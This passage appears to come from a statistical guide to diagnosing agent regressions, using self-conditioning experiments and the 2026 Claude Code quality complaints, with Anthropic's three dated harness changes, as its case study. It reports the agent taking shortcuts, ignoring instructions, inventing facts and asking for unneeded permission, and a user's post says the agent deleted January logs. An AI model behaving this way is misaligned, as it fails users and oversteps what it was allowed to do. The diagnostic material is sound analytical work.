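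Thinking models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, behaved differently. With thinking switched on, the Qwen3 models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may train a model to solve the task instead of continuing the pattern in its context, or the models may treat each turn afresh because the system deletes their earlier reasoning from the context. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. Instructing ordinary Gemma3 models to reason step by step did not remove the effect, so written reasoning alone is not enough to prevent it.

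Showing a Gemma3 model only its most recent turns also let it stay accurate for longer. This works for a running total because the model needs only the latest value, but an agent that needs a decision from an hour ago would no longer see it.

The design is strong, but the largest models had only 20 to 50 runs each, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 7 to 11 percentage points. Evidence from realistic tasks is weaker. The researchers read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and estimated that 20%, 33% and 48% of them resembled self-conditioning. They did not alter the histories in those runs, so an agent may have repeated a mistake because the task was hard. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. An analyst working with a newer system should repeat the experiment on it, since the effect was clear in some of the tested models and absent in others.

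### Interventions that separate the causes

An analyst who can rerun the tasks can vary both their order and whether the agent starts each one with an empty context. The table shows the conditions under which each cause would still produce persistence.

| Cause | Original order, context kept | Random order, context kept | Original order, context cleared | Random order, context cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
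| Batches of hard tasks | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Earlier outputs, or an internal state that depends on the context | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Software, serving or judge that changes during the rerun | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If persistence remains only when the tasks keep their original order, the tasks are causing it. Causes can also combine. A batch of hard tasks may fill the context with errors that then affect easy tasks. In that case, either shuffling the tasks or clearing the context reduces the persistence, but only doing both removes it.

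Clearing the context removes everything in it, so the result doesn't show which part mattered. For a finer test, the analyst can follow Sinha and colleagues and replace only the flagged outputs with clean ones of similar length. If later outputs improve, the errors themselves were causing more errors. If they improve only when the analyst removes the whole conversation, the cause is something else in it, such as a user's instruction or an internal state that the conversation keeps producing. For work that builds on earlier steps, such as programming, a correct summary can replace the deleted history.

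Neither experiment can recreate last month's software. To study how it behaved, the analyst needs saved outputs from a fixed set of prompts that ran regularly throughout the period. Because the prompts never change, a batch of hard tasks cannot affect the results. Running the same prompts through the finished product and directly through the model's API helps locate a change. If only the product's results get worse, the fault is probably in the software around the model. But the prompts must reproduce the conditions of real use, including long sessions and pauses.

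Scores on fixed prompts can still fall because the judge changed. To check this, the analyst shuffles saved outputs from both periods and scores them all with one frozen version of the judge. Suppose March's outputs averaged 82 with March's judge, and April's averaged 76 with April's judge. If the April outputs average 81 with March's judge, the change in judge accounts for five of the six points. Li's monitor used fixed human labels for the same purpose.

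The last check is to compare the start of the regime with a complete, dated list of configuration changes. If a team ships two evenly spaced changes a week, every date falls within two days of one, so a match in time is weak evidence. A change that reached only some users is much more informative, because if it caused the decline, those users should get worse results from that date and everyone else should not.

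### Claude Code in March and April 2026

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code argued with Anthropic about whether the agent had got worse. LeadDev reported complaints on Reddit, X and GitHub that the agent ignored instructions, took shortcuts and made more mistakes on complex work it had handled well before. According to Fortune (2026), several users said they had cancelled their subscriptions, and some felt Anthropic had "gaslit" them by dismissing their complaints.

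The most detailed complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. She published an analysis of more than 6,800 sessions, nearly 235,000 tool calls and nearly 18,000 blocks of reasoning, and dated the decline to around February. TechRadar reported that the number of times a script detected Claude giving up early, avoiding responsibility or asking for unnecessary permission rose from zero in early March to about ten a day. Laurenzo also found that Claude had moved away from a "research-first" approach that began with reading files.

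*Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), a GitHub user's analysis with matching counts, linked the decline to a setting that hid the model's reasoning, which Anthropic had begun to roll out in February. According to the post, Claude produced the analysis and had deleted the January logs containing most of the user's work, so only summary figures remained for that month. The user considered January normal, so the baseline had the weakest data.

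The number of tool calls makes this evidence look more precise than it is. The sessions came from one group's work, and if the group took on harder projects in March, its sessions could all look worse at the same time. A count that begins at exactly zero also needs checking, because the script may not have been running in the same form before the rise.

Other critics pointed to falling benchmark scores, but Paul Calcraft objected that the benchmark runs were not comparable. Scores can differ between runs with different questions or settings even if the model has not changed, so such a drop is not evidence of a decline. But this objection rules out only one argument for a decline, and Claude Code had in fact got worse for many users.

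### Anthropic's first replies

Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied to Laurenzo on GitHub and in the Hacker News thread *Issue: Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks*. He wrote that the February setting hid the model's reasoning from the screen without changing how much it reasoned. If so, the setting did not cause the decline, even though the two seemed to start together. Anthropic also pointed to a cut in the default "effort" from high to medium. Effort controls how long the model thinks before it acts.

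That explanation did not fit every user. Cherny read five transcripts from one user and confirmed that every request had used high effort. He noticed that the model had produced no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number, and that the turns with deep reasoning were correct. He suspected adaptive thinking, a feature that lets the model decide how much to reason on each turn, and suggested a setting that turns it off.

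Five transcripts chosen because something went wrong cannot establish this cause. The analyst also needs to know how often the model skips its reasoning and still answers correctly. A user could test the cause properly by switching adaptive thinking off, as suggested, in randomly chosen sessions and comparing the rate of invented facts with the rate in the other sessions.

### Three dated changes

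Anthropic published its findings in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* on 23 April, about seven weeks after the first fault. The company named three changes to the product and said that the API was unaffected. The last column of the table adds a comparison that could isolate each change.

| Change | In effect | Who was exposed | Useful comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Users of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 who kept the default | Users who had chosen high effort themselves |
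| Older reasoning deleted at every turn | 26 March to 10 April | Sessions with the same two models that had been idle for over an hour | Sessions without a long pause |
| Strict word limits in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Users of Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 | The same tasks without the limits |

Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, concluded that the complaints were justified and that the harness was at fault, not the models. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains why users reported such different symptoms. Each change affected a different part of the traffic on its own schedule, so two users could correctly report different problems or different start times.

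The second change was a bug. Anthropic had meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to an idle session, to make resuming it cheaper. Instead, the software kept deleting it at every turn for the rest of the session. The agent kept working, but increasingly without a record of why it had made its earlier edits, so it became forgetful and repetitive. The Qwen3 models in the running-total experiment did well without their earlier reasoning, but they did not need it to find the next total.

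In a log, this bug could easily look like a lasting internal state. A session starts normally, switches to forgetful behaviour and stays that way. A hidden Markov model might well find two states, and opening a new session would restore the normal one, just as it would remove self-conditioning. An analyst can identify the bug because the switch follows a pause of more than an hour, and only from 26 March. Users may return from a break with different requests, so the analyst should compare the change in behaviour after these pauses with the change after similar pauses before that date.

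Anthropic began investigating in early March but found the reports hard to tell from normal variation in user feedback. At first, neither its evaluations nor its staff's use reproduced the problems. An evaluation that runs every task in a fresh session without pauses cannot trigger a bug that depends on a pause. Two unrelated experiments, one of them a change in how the product displayed reasoning, also hid the bug during testing. Finding the cause took more than a week.

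Averages over all users would have helped little. Suppose a bug affects 5% of sessions and raises their failure rate from 10% to 20%. The overall failure rate rises only from 10% to 10.5%. A one-sided test at the 5% level would need about 45,000 sessions from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting this. If the test included only the affected kind of session, about 160 from each period would be enough, but nobody knows which kind to examine until someone suspects the cause.

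The word limits had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found their effect by ablation, removing lines from the system prompt and measuring performance without them. One evaluation in a broader set showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. If that means a fall from 80% to 77% of tasks solved, a test with the same error rate and power would need about 2,300 tasks for each version of the prompt. Using the same tasks for both would reduce this to about 680, if the two versions gave different results on 10% of them. Anthropic doesn't give the number of tasks or a margin of error. With many lines and evaluations to compare, the drop could be due to chance, although finding it in two models makes that less likely.

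The three changes don't explain every complaint. Laurenzo and benvanik both dated the decline to February, before the first change. Anthropic also released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code that month, so a new model, a different display of its reasoning and any change in the users' own work all coincided. Anthropic did not list adaptive thinking among the causes. Between 11 and 15 April, none of the three faults was active for users who had installed the latest update, so their complaints about those five days would be the best place to look for another cause.

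Anthropic now plans to gradually roll out changes that could reduce quality. If it chooses at random which users receive a change first, the remaining users show what would have happened without it. Hard tasks, a new judge or another update would affect both groups alike, so the difference between them would measure the effect of the change.
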